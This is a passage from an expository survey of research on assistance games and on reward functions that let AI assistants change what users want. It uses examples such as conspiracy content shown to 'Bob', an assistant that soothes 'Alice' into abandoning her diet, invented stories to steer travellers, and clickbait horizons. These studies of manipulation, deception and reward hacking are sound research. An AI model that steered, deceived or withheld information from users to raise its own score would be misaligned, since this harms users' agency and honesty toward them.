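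The parameter $\theta$ also puts a value on every outcome, not only on the first choice. For a traveller who just wants a rest, the easy weekend might be worth 0.8 of the hard one. With the earlier chances of success, trying for the easy weekend is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.30 for the hard one, so the assistant gains if the traveller agrees to switch. Switching is also the right choice by the traveller's original preferences. But the payoff is the same whether the traveller agreed after an honest report on seats or an invented story about a strike, unless $\theta$ gives weight to how the decision was made. A fixed goal therefore removes the reward for changing what the traveller values, but it can still reward deceiving the traveller into agreeing.

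*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts assistance games with training on human feedback. Annotators can be fooled into approving of unhelpful actions, which rewards deception, whereas performance in an assistance game depends on the true reward. The paper also shows that such games can be solved with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. In its version of the building game Minecraft, a player wants to build a particular house and the assistant has to work out which one. Each correct block placed or removed adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

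A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero does better by learning to predict the player's actions and the rewards, then using those predictions to search ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it with a simulated player on houses it had not seen in training. The simulated player completed 70.8% of the house with 200 block actions on its own, and 79.8% with 158 when the assistant helped. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

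These results show that an assistant can infer a complicated goal and act on it. They are weaker evidence about whether an assistant would steer a user's goals, since one that can only move around and place or break blocks has few ways to persuade a user to want a different house. The training program also compared the blocks with a known right answer, a house chosen before the episode began, much as τ-bench compares a booking with an instruction written in advance.

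A developer who trains on live users has no such record and must use an estimate of $\theta$ instead. If the estimate comes from the last request or from a rating, the score again depends on something the assistant can influence. Simulated users with known goals avoid this problem, but then training depends on how well the simulation predicts human behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues consider building an accurate human model one of the approach's main difficulties.

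### Influence on what people see, do and reveal

An assistant that shares the person's goal exactly can still have reasons to limit what the person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study games in which neither player sees everything. They define an action as interfering with observation if it gives the person less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. They find three reasons the best policy may include such actions.

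The assistant may know something it cannot easily say. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a user asks for a list of ten versions of a software package. Only some are available, and only some of those work with the user's other software. The assistant knows which ones are compatible and the user doesn't, so the best policy is to hide the incompatible ones. If the assistant can send any message without penalty, at least one optimal policy involves hiding nothing. Emmons and colleagues still expect such interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

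An assistant can also learn a user's preferences by hiding or altering information. For example, a user choosing between two computers on a cluster might care a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors and only slightly about the brand of its main processor. If neither machine has the graphics hardware, the choice reveals only the slight preference. The assistant can make one machine appear to have the hardware, see which one the user picks, and use what it learns in later bookings. A travel assistant could do the same by listing a flight that does not exist. This reason to hide or alter information also disappears if the user and assistant can communicate freely with each other.

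The third reason is that people make mistakes. In one example, a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. In the model, people choose more reliably when the options differ more in value. With the model's precision parameter set to 1, the average payoff is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so withholding the detail helps slightly.

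Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about how likely each state of the world is. Users of a commercial assistant rarely know its policy. A traveller who sees a shortened list of flights cannot tell whether the assistant left out unsuitable flights or ones that are hard to book.

An assistant can also override a goal without changing it, simply by guessing wrong and being impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the shape the person wants needs the next block at the side, while the other shape can take it either at the side or on top. The robot assumes that people place blocks as if they were working alone. If its belief in the correct shape was $b$,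 seeing a block at the side can raise that belief to at most

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With $b = 0.25$ this is 0.40, so the robot still picks the wrong shape and finishes it. It does the same if the person puts the block on top. If $b$ starts below one third, nothing the person does at that point will get the right shape built.

The robot can fix this by treating the placement as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the other shape could have shown this by placing the block on top, so a block at the side suggests the shape that needs it there. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a certain class of games, this reasoning identifies the goal in one step from any starting belief, but they tested it only on a simple block-building task. The stubborn robot had no incentive to build the wrong shape, because that lowered its own payoff. An assistant that begins nearly certain that travellers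 are flexible could treat a firm request for the hard weekend the same way.

### Preferences that change from round to round

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows for changing goals by letting the person's preference differ in every round. In round $t$, the person sees the current preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward that depends on $\theta^{(t)}$.

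They measure success by regret, which compares the pair's total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same preferences. Their algorithms let the two sides learn separately and earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of that best total, minus a shortfall. Over $T$ rounds, the shortfall grows in proportion to $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, or $T^{1/2}$ if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero in both cases. They also prove, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage.

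This payoff follows whatever the person wants now, like the one that caused trouble earlier, but here the assistant has no incentive to change what the person will want next because it has no means of doing so. The model fixes the whole sequence of preferences before the first round. A traveller may want mountains in spring and the sea in autumn, and nothing the assistant says in spring affects what the traveller wants in autumn.

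An appendix drops this restriction and lets an opponent choose each preference after seeing how the earlier rounds went. With three possible preferences and two signals for the person to send, the opponent can hold the pair to an expected success rate of one half, while some fixed pair of policies would have succeeded in at least two thirds of the rounds. Regret therefore grows by at least a sixth of a point per round, however many rounds are played. This explains why Ananthakrishnan and colleagues fix the sequence in advance. It reveals little about steering, because the opponent picks the preferences hardest for the pair, whereas a steered user would move toward easier ones.

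Regret would also fail to detect steering, because it compares the assistant with the best policy in hindsight using the preferences that actually occurred. If an assistant talked the traveller into an easy weekend every time, that policy would also be evaluated only on easy weekends, and the assistant's regret could be almost zero.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) assumes that interaction with a system can change what people want, whether by design or as a by-product of optimization. It treats such change as natural but large or rapid shifts that come mainly from the system as a problem, especially if they leave people worse off. It therefore limits both the size of each shift and the total over a period. These limits restrict steering but don't remove the incentive for it, because an assistant scored on how well it satisfies the user's current wishes could still gain by steering those wishes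 up to the limit.

### Influence that is meant to help

Some researchers build influence into the assistant deliberately. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model people who are still learning what they like. The name comes from slot machines, and each option, or "arm", pays out at random from its own fixed distribution. In each round, the person requests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or a different one, and the person receives the reward. The robot never sees the reward and has to infer it from the person's later requests.

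If the person already knows which arm is best and requests it most often, the robot can simply pull whichever arm the person has requested most, and its expected losses stay finite however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail when the person is still learning and always requests the arm that has done best so far. After one disappointing result from the better arm, the person may stop requesting it. The robot then keeps pulling the other arm, so neither learns that the first was better.

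A robot that accounts for the person's learning makes the person try every arm, less and less often over time, and otherwise follows the most common request. Chan and colleagues prove that this settles on the best arm in the long run if the person requests the arm with the highest average reward so far more often than any other. In their simulations, the policies had roughly three stages, in which the robot explored on the person's behalf, watched what the person then chose, and acted on those choices. The exploring stage appeared only when the robot's model accounted for the person's learning.

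Better learners were not always easier to help. Someone who repeats a choice after a success and switches at random after a failure will, alone, keep returning to bad options forever. But the robot can tell from each request exactly whether the last try succeeded, so with the right robot the pair can do as well as the best possible learner who sees every reward.

The robot in this model changes what people ask for, sometimes by overriding their requests, but it has no incentive to move them toward easy options because its payoff is the person's own enjoyment, and the model fixes what the person enjoys at the start. An assistant could usefully suggest a traveller's first trip to the mountains, but the model cannot represent a traveller who comes to love mountains because the assistant kept booking trips there.

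*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) models a person with an internal parameter that changes with what they observe. The parameter can represent their beliefs about a robot's physics, their preferences or their goal. The robot uses recordings of people learning as they acted to estimate how the parameter changes, then accounts for those changes when it plans. The team tested this with simulated people and in a study where participants steered a robot arm. The robot's interventions helped teach participants to control it better.

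In that study the robot was teaching people something true, since an arm's inertia doesn't depend on what its operator believes, but there is no such outside standard for goals. Tian and colleagues give the example of an operator who sets out for one target and switches to another on realizing that it is easier to reach. Their planner looks for changes to the internal parameter that raise the robot's reward. If that reward counted reaching whatever target the operator currently had in mind, the planner could increase the reward by encouraging the switch.

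A robot can also find out what people want by influencing them. Pancakes and muffins both begin with batter, so watching someone mix it does not reveal which they are making. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that guides people toward "critical decision points", where different goals call for different next actions. The robot starts with a list of possible goals and several ways of pursuing each. It rates a situation by how much the predicted next actions differ across goals, and looks ahead for moves that lead to informative situations while still making progress on the task.

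The method was tested on a cooking task with up to 30 possible meals, in simulation and with a physical robot. It identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods. In a game of hide-and-seek, the robot also used it to work out the hider's strategy and caught the hider sooner, so this kind of influence can also be used against a person.

Ghose and colleagues assume that people do not switch goals partway through a task. If the robot brought out the muffin tin to see how the cook reacted, and the cook then decided to make muffins, the method would record muffins as having been the goal all along.

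### Cake, toast and clarifying questions

The worry about easier goals also applies to a cooking assistant that learns what to make from its user's reactions. Toast is easier to make than cake, so the assistant has an incentive to persuade the user to want toast if it can.

How much the assistant can reshape the user's goals depends on how the two interact. If the user only ranks finished dinners, the assistant has little room to persuade. A user who never gets a decent pizza may settle for lasagne, but would still choose the pizza if it were offered. If they cook together and the assistant can ask questions, it can mention that toast is healthier or more popular, or ask whether something light might be nicer tonight. By this argument, assistance games look riskier than rankings because they involve more conversation.

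The argument about incentives requires a payoff that follows the user's revised wish, as the final-goal score does in the booking example. In the standard game, persuading a user who wants cake to order toast does not change $\theta$, so toast is worth no more to that user than before. The argument therefore fails there, but it holds for a system scored on ratings after the meal, or on an estimate of $\theta$ that is revised to match the latest order.

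A fixed payoff can also be too strict, depending on what $\theta$ records. Suppose the assistant suggests an unfamiliar dish, and the user doubts it, tries it and loves it. This counts as a success if $\theta$ describes what the user enjoys, as it would in the bandit model, but as a failure if $\theta$ records what the user first ordered.

Assistance games reward asking questions, because a better estimate of $\theta$ leads to better help, but each question can still influence the answer. In the standard game, a leading question is usually less informative, because the reply reflects the wording more than the user's tastes. The assistant can allow for this only if it models people as suggestible. If it assumes that people always answer from $\theta$, it will treat a "yes" to the question about something light as good evidence and make toast for someone who wanted cake, even though its payoff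 gave it no reason to prefer toast.

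## Scores that follow users whose goals change

In an assistance game, the user's goal, or the whole sequence of goals, is fixed before the assistant acts, so the assistant cannot gain by changing it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a user's goals can change, sometimes because of what the assistant does, and the designer has to decide which version of the user judges each step. The paper compares eight ways of deciding, each of which either rewards influence that the user may not want or makes the assistant so cautious that in many settings it does nothing.

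### A user with more than one reward function

The usual model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a state inside the user. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process is the tuple

$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle.$$

Here $S$ is the set of states of the outside world, such as which seats are free, and $A$ is the set of the assistant's actions. $\Theta$ is the set of the user's possible states, and each state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next outside state and user state, so one remark from the assistant can change both the booking and the traveller's state.

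A user state is broader than a goal and includes anything about the person that affects how they would rate an action, such as tastes, beliefs and mood. Each state's reward function rates every action, including those taken while the user is in another state, so a single action can have several values. For example, a traveller set on the hard weekend can have an opinion about how the assistant should treat them if they come to prefer the easy one, and can have a different opinion once they do.

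Carroll and colleagues argue that a designer can't avoid the problem by including the user's state in the ordinary state and using one reward function that depends on it. If that function scores each step according to the user's state at that step, the designer has adopted one of the eight rules without arguing for it. Otherwise, the designer still has to choose a rule.

To define influence, they compare the assistant with a policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ that always does nothing. The user may still change under that policy, and the probabilities of the different paths make up the user's natural evolution. A policy $\pi$ influences the user if

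$$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. A scoring rule has an influence incentive, in the sense used so far, if all of its best-scoring policies do this.

The definition of an influence incentive includes side effects. Suppose a rule rewards an assistant only for behaving as randomly as possible. The best policy does not depend on the user, but random behaviour may still leave users with different goals than they would otherwise have had, and in that case the rule has an influence incentive. Keeping a user's goals the same also counts as influence if they would have changed had the user been left alone.

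The last definition concerns disagreement between versions of the same person. Write $V_\theta(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can be expected to earn when user state $\theta$ judges every step. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is the best one by the lights of every user state that can occur, that is, if no $\pi$ satisfies

$$V_\theta(\pi) \geq V_\theta(\pi') \quad \text{for every policy } \pi' \text{ and every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

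A person can change a great deal without creating ambiguity, as long as every version of them agrees on what the assistant should do. When the versions disagree, whatever the assistant does will fall short for at least one of them.

### The same sum with three different judges

A designer resolves the ambiguity, well or badly, by choosing a score. Real-time reward lets the user judge each step as they are at that step:

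$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Final reward lets the user at the end judge everything, including what happened before they became that person:

$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Initial reward gives the whole job to the user at the start:

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

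Each formula has a rough counterpart in how developers score assistants. If the user rates every reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or has to pick one of two replies before the conversation can continue, a system that maximizes the total is maximizing something like real-time reward. A single rating of the whole conversation, given at the end, corresponds to final reward. Initial reward corresponds to asking a user beforehand what they want, fitting a reward model to the answers, and then training the assistant over long simulated conversations without asking again. A goal that an annotator writes down before the conversation, as in τ-bench, also corresponds to initial reward.

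These matches are loose, and Carroll and colleagues list the conditions they depend on. The conversation has to reveal enough about the user's state for the system to respond to it, people in the same state have to change in the same ways, and training has to cover the states that real users will be in. The rater also has to be the person in the conversation. When paid annotators rate transcripts of other people's conversations, the direct incentive is to influence the annotators, and the effect on users depends on how similar they are to the annotators. If the other conditions fail, the learned reward function mixes ratings from many people in many states. Carroll and colleagues expect this to create influence incentives too, but they would be much harder to identify.

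### Bob and the conspiracy content

Their simplest example has one outside state and two user states. The user, Bob, is either his natural self or a conspiracy theorist. At each step the system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or do nothing, which makes him his natural self. Bob rates these actions differently in each state.

| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
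|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, whereas Bob the conspiracy theorist always wants to see it, even if he stops being one. No policy is best for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose Bob starts as his natural self and the system maximizes real-time reward. Doing nothing gives a reward of 10 at every step. Showing the content gives −100 at the first step, because natural Bob is still the judge, and 100 at every step after that. Doing nothing is better over two steps, with a total of 20 against 0, but showing the content is better over three, with 100 against 30. Over $H$ steps, showing the content totals $100(H-2)$ and doing nothing totals $10H$, so whenever $H$ is at least 3, the best policy is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist at once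 and keep him one. Natural Bob's objection lowers the score only at the first step, because the conspiracy theorist judges every step after that.

Under final reward, his objection doesn't count. Every action is scored by the goals Bob has after the last one, so showing the content once earns 100 instead of 10, and showing it three times earns 300 instead of 30. The assistant has no loss to make up, so it doesn't need a long conversation. This rule is the more dangerous of the two for an assistant that is good at persuasion, because the people it has persuaded by the end also rate how it persuaded them.

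Initial reward scores the system by the preferences Bob starts with. If he starts as his natural self, three steps of conspiracy content are worth −300, so the system doesn't show it to him. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him the content. If he then drifted back to his natural self by chance, the system would turn him into a conspiracy theorist again, regardless of what he wanted by then. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

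### Alice and her diet

Bob's case may seem easy to judge because conspiracy theories are false and most people would side with natural Bob. Alice's case is closer to what an ordinary assistant might do. For health reasons, she asks her assistant to help her eat better and refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food.

Suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and the assistant learned during training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. Its best policy is then to disregard her original request and routinely support her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up satisfied, and nothing in the example suggests she is pretending. If asked at the end, she would approve of how the assistant calmed her, but she would have been horrified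 by it when she made her original request.

A satisfaction score cannot distinguish this assistant from one that simply respected a change of heart, because in both cases Alice asks for a burger, gets one and is pleased. *Constructive Alignment* makes the more general argument that a standard based only on whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences cannot separate systems that respect their agency from systems that get compliance by shaping what they want.

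Scoring against Alice's first request would remove the reward for soothing her. This is easier to justify here than usual, because she expected to weaken and her request was explicitly about what she would ask for later. But people are sometimes right to give up a resolution. If a doctor told Alice a year later that her diet no longer mattered, an assistant that scored itself against her original request would keep refusing her and still score well.

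### Derek the poet

Carroll and colleagues show that initial reward can still give an assistant an incentive to change the user, even though later versions of the user have no effect on the score. They adapt an example from *Reasons and Persons*, a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their example, a user named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he finds that he dislikes it.

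The best policy by the original Derek's standards is to push him into poetry and keep pushing. Every best-scoring policy therefore changes what he wants, and he comes to reject the goal that the assistant is scored on. Unlike the traveller, whose switch could only lower a score based on the original goal, Derek cannot achieve his original goal without changing what he wants. The standard assistance game also fixes the goal at the start, so it can have the same problem.

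Derek the poet rates each further step of this life at −10. Over a hundred steps his total by the real-time rule is close to −1,000, while the score based on his initial goal keeps rising. A designer could make the later Derek arbitrarily miserable in the model without changing what the assistant should do under initial reward. One could defend this for the first few steps, since Derek knew poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway, and people are entitled to value things other than happiness. That defense is harder to accept once Derek has given up the ambition and the assistant is still holding him to it.

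Initial reward can also give an assistant a reason to prevent harmless changes. Carroll and colleagues describe a variant of Overcooked, a game in which a person and a robot make onion soup together. The person begins by caring about the team's score and about carrying finished soups to the counter, and comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Putting a single onion in a pot will make them start to like working with onions, and they may then prefer a different way of playing. A robot that maximizes initial reward would therefore stop the person from picking up an onion, even when using it would raise the team's score. A robot that maximizes real-time reward could gain by blocking the plates until the person gives up and turns to onions, because each soup needs three onions but only one delivery, so a person who likes onions has more to enjoy. Both cases are thought experiments about what would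 score best, and no robot was trained to do either.

One fix is to record the user's goal again periodically. This helps Derek, at least for a while, because an assistant that always acts on his current wishes stops encouraging him once he is unhappy. If his old ambition then returns, the assistant starts encouraging him again. Updating the record doesn't help Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist, since he will ask for more of the same every time. For a user like Alice, the new record would also include whatever the assistant's earlier messages had led her to want.

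### How far ahead the score reaches

The optimization horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count when the system chooses an action. Shortening it seems like a simple way to remove the incentive to influence people. With a horizon of one or two steps, for example, a system that maximizes real-time reward does not influence natural Bob. Researchers had disagreed about whether shortening the horizon works. Some argued for keeping systems myopic, while others gave examples of one-step systems with incentives to influence people. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating the different effects of changing the horizon.

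A longer horizon lets an assistant influence users in more ways. If changing a user's view takes ten turns, an assistant trained on five-turn conversations never completes the change, so training cannot reward it. The same limit applies to good influence, such as teaching someone a difficult idea.

It also gives the gains from influence more time to outweigh the initial loss. Persuasion usually lowers the score at first, if only because the assistant could have spent those turns on something the user already wanted. In the traveller example, suppose the remarks about crowds persuade only one traveller in ten and lose 0.1 points through annoyance. With the same booking chances as before, the expected gain on a single trip is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which is less than the loss. If travellers who switch keep their new preference and come back for a second trip, the expected gain is 0.12, so steering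 raises a score that follows their current wishes.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for real-time reward. Their Theorem 1 concerns situations with finitely many outside states and just two user states, the original $\theta_A$ and the influenced $\theta_B$. Nothing happens by chance, the user reaches $\theta_B$ only if the system takes a particular influence action, and there is no way back. Define the long-run average reward of a policy, starting from outside state $s$ and user state $\theta$, as

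$$\bar{r}(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, U_{\text{real-time}}(\text{first } h \text{ steps} \mid \pi, s, \theta).$$

Let $s_0$ be the outside state at the start and $s'$ the one just after the influence action. If for some $\epsilon > 0$ there is a policy $\pi$ with

$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta_B) - \max_{\pi_A} \bar{r}(\pi_A, s_0, \theta_A) > \epsilon,$$

where the maximum covers all policies that never influence the user, then real-time reward has an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon. In words, influence eventually wins if the influenced user can be made to give higher ratings on average, in the long run, than the original user ever could. The reason is that getting the user to $\theta_B$ costs a fixed amount, while the advantage of having done so grows with every further step.

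Bob doesn't quite fit the theorem, because he returns to his natural self when the system does nothing, but the direct calculation gives the same result. If the change were permanent, the theorem would apply with long-run averages of 100 and 10. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it doesn't depend on whether the influence is bad. A language tutor could also satisfy it if pupils came to love novels in the new language and rated their lessons more highly as a result.

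### When a short horizon is worse

The remaining effect works in the other direction, because a longer horizon can include costs that a shorter one misses. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example. A user who trusts a news feed gives clickbait a higher immediate reward than real news, but then becomes disillusioned and values everything in the feed less.

In an example with invented numbers, a trusting user rates news at 10 and clickbait at 15, while a user disillusioned by clickbait rates nothing above 2 from then on. A system that looks one step ahead serves clickbait. Over two steps, starting with clickbait scores at most 17, two pieces of news score 20, and news followed by clickbait scores 25. A system that looks two steps ahead therefore starts with news, but it still has an incentive to serve clickbait at the last step, when losing the user's trust can no longer lower its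 score. If it plans two steps ahead again before each action, it never reaches that last step and always serves news. This kind of reasoning was part of YouTube's motivation for trying longer horizons.

Together, the examples show that none of the three judges is reliable. The table gives the best policy for each example. Bob's covers at least three steps and starts from his natural self, Derek's covers a longer period, and the news feed's covers two steps.

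| Who judges | Bob | Derek | News feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user at each step | Show conspiracy content | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait |
| The user at the end | Show conspiracy content | Push him into poetry, then stop at the last step | News |
| The user at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry throughout | Clickbait throughout |

The bottom right entry arises because the trusting user at the start rates clickbait at 15 every time, and later disappointment cannot lower that score. The middle entry for Derek is odder, and makes sense only if stopping at the last step restores his ambition, so that an ambitious Derek looks back on his years as a poet and approves of them. Carroll and colleagues consider each row unacceptable in at least one case, but add that these are normative judgements and that readers may disagree.

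Lengthening the horizon can also create an incentive to influence users and then remove it. In one of their constructed cases, doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence costs 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one point each step and eventually turning negative. With a horizon of one step, the system cannot bring the influence about. From two to five steps it can, but it would score less than by doing nothing. From six to fifteen steps influence scores best (19 against 15 at fifteen steps), and from sixteen steps on doing nothing scores best again. A developer who tested horizons of four and twenty would find no problem at either and might conclude that ten was safe.

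A real system could influence users in many ways, each with its own thresholds. A feed with a longer horizon might stop serving clickbait and start building habits that keep people coming back, a strategy that takes too long for a one-step system to discover. In general, a designer can use the horizon to remove a particular kind of influence whose drawbacks and benefits are well understood, but not to remove all influence.

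### Myopic scoring of assistants

The shortest possible horizon is one step. If each reply counts as one action, this is already common practice for chat assistants, since standard reinforcement learning from human feedback is myopic: it rewards a single reply regardless of the rest of the conversation. But one can also treat each word or word fragment as an action, with an annotator who judges the whole reply after reading to the end. The method then looks more like final reward, and the assistant has an incentive to win the annotator over by flattery, an air of authority or leaving things out. Since the training procedure is the same under both interpretations, a one-step horizon does nothing to prevent persuasion within a single reply.

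A myopic system also has no incentive to undo influence that has already happened. Judged one step at a time, leaving natural Bob alone scores 10 and not doing so scores −100, so the system leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, for whatever reason, showing him more content scores 100 and doing nothing scores −100, so the system keeps him that way.

The usual objection to short horizons is that they make systems less capable, because many useful actions pay off late. *MONA* (2025) proposes a way around this. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the expected sum of its present and future rewards, whereas under this method the agent considers only the reward of its next action:

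$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi} \; r(s_i, \pi(s_i)).$$

An overseer provides the foresight by approving or disapproving of each action according to where it seems likely to lead. The approval must not depend on what actually happens later, because the assistant could then earn reward for multi-step tricks again.

The method targets reward hacking over many steps, and its value against goal reshaping depends on who the overseer is. An overseer other than the user could recognize where the assistant's remark about crowds was heading and withhold approval. But if the user is the overseer, the assistant's reply can change the person who has to approve it. The assistant would have no incentive to plan persuasion over many replies, but it would still have an incentive to make each reply persuasive.

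It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict some long-term result, such as how long a user will stay in the session, and the system always picks the action with the best predicted result. Each choice considers only one action. But the developer then collects data on what happened after deployment, retrains the predictor and repeats the process. Carroll and colleagues point out that this loop is a form of policy improvement, a standard procedure in reinforcement learning, and that with accurate enough predictions it ends at the same policy as full long-horizon training. By their account, YouTube's recommender worked roughly like this in 2016. An assistant that a company retrains every week on whether users came back would work the same way, even if each training example contained a single reply. Predictions are never perfect and users change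 for other reasons, so a real system may fall well short of that endpoint.

### What counts as doing nothing

This model measures all influence against the do-nothing policy, but it is often unclear what that policy is for an assistant. A traveller who asks a question and gets no reply may well abandon the trip, so silence would itself affect what they want. If the traveller searched alone instead, which is the other baseline considered earlier, their goals would naturally evolve differently.

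The clickbait example depends on such a choice. Carroll and colleagues treat serving news as doing nothing because they expect that a feed ranked by upvotes would show news by default, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default instead, a system that served only news would count as influencing users, by keeping them from becoming disillusioned, even though its behavior and the users' final state would be the same as when news is the default.

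The definition also does not account for the size of an effect. Raising the chance that a user changes their mind from 10% counts as influence whether the new chance is 11% or 90%, and answering any question will probably change somebody's beliefs a little. The definition is useful for proving things about scoring rules, but as a test for a real product it would classify nearly everything as influence. A regulator or developer would also need to measure how much influence there is and of what kind. Carroll and colleagues defend the baseline as a tool for theoretical analysis. They add that when it is especially hard to say what doing nothing would mean, that is a reason for more caution about influence.

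### Where the numbers come from

The result depends on the ratings chosen for Bob. If natural Bob rated the content at −1,000, real-time reward would recommend it only from the thirteenth step. If Bob disliked the content in both of his states, there would be no ambiguity and no incentive. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their examples depend on the numbers, but they chose values that a developer might plausibly get by asking each Bob to rate every action. They claim only that each scoring rule can fail, and one example is enough to show that. A toy model cannot show how often the rules fail with real users.

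A defender of real-time reward could even argue that, if the numbers are right, making Bob a conspiracy theorist is best for him because the later gains outweigh the early loss. This assumes that Bob's good over time is the sum of his ratings, which philosophers have long disputed, and that a point of reward is worth the same for natural Bob as for the conspiracy theorist. Natural Bob could defeat the calculation by expressing stronger disapproval for longer horizons, but the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

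The assumption about comparing points can fail even when every version of the user agrees. In another of their examples, an ordinary user rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, while an influenced user rates them at 25 and 20. Both prefer that the system do nothing, by the same margin. Over three steps, doing nothing throughout earns 15. Influencing the user twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. This course scores higher under real-time reward, although both versions of the user oppose it, because the influenced user rates both options higher. An assistant that learned to put people in a generous mood before they rated it would likewise get higher ratings, even if the influence made its help less welcome to them.

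### The same mathematics for a trainer and a manipulator

Diana is tired, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out, which energizes her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she won't feel like it.

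These numbers are the same as Bob's, the actions have the same effects, and the two user states are connected in the same way, so the two cases are mathematically identical. Many people would side with natural Bob and with energized Diana. But an assistant scored only on the mathematics must treat the two cases alike, so it will either nudge Diana and make Bob a conspiracy theorist or leave both of them as they are. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right choice, if there is one, may not be identifiable from the structure of the problem. The developer of a single-purpose fitness app could decide to go by what energized Diana wants. A general assistant covers too many subjects, including health, politics and holidays, for anyone to make that decision separately for each case.

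One response is that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, and that a fuller description would include Bob's new false beliefs and Diana's exercise. Carroll and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that developers could elicit everything relevant through user ratings. The model also cannot directly express what people think about being changed. Its reward functions can rate an action that happens to influence the user, as natural Bob's does, but not the change from one user state to another. A user who is glad to be talked out of a plan by good reasons, but would hate to be talked out of it by tricks, has to express this by rating particular actions. The model would need to include Franklin and colleagues' "preference-change preferences" explicitly, and Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it in this direction.

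Users may also change what they ask for because their beliefs change. One traveller might give up the hard weekend after learning that it has sold out, and another because of an invented story about a strike. Both move to a new user state in which they ask for the easy weekend. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief alone should generally not count as a change in someone's reward function. But they define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from that person's feedback, and current methods do not separate what people want from what they believe, how hungry they are or how they feel that day. A system that learned user states with current methods could therefore record the same change for both travellers.

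## What recommender systems trained for engagement showed

Much of the research on systems that change what their users want concerns recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or articles a person sees next. Companies usually score them on engagement, such as clicks, likes or time spent. The content affects the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, and the clicks are the reward. A recommender can therefore get more clicks by finding content that suits the user or by changing the user so that they click more.

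### Two conditions for an incentive to control opinions

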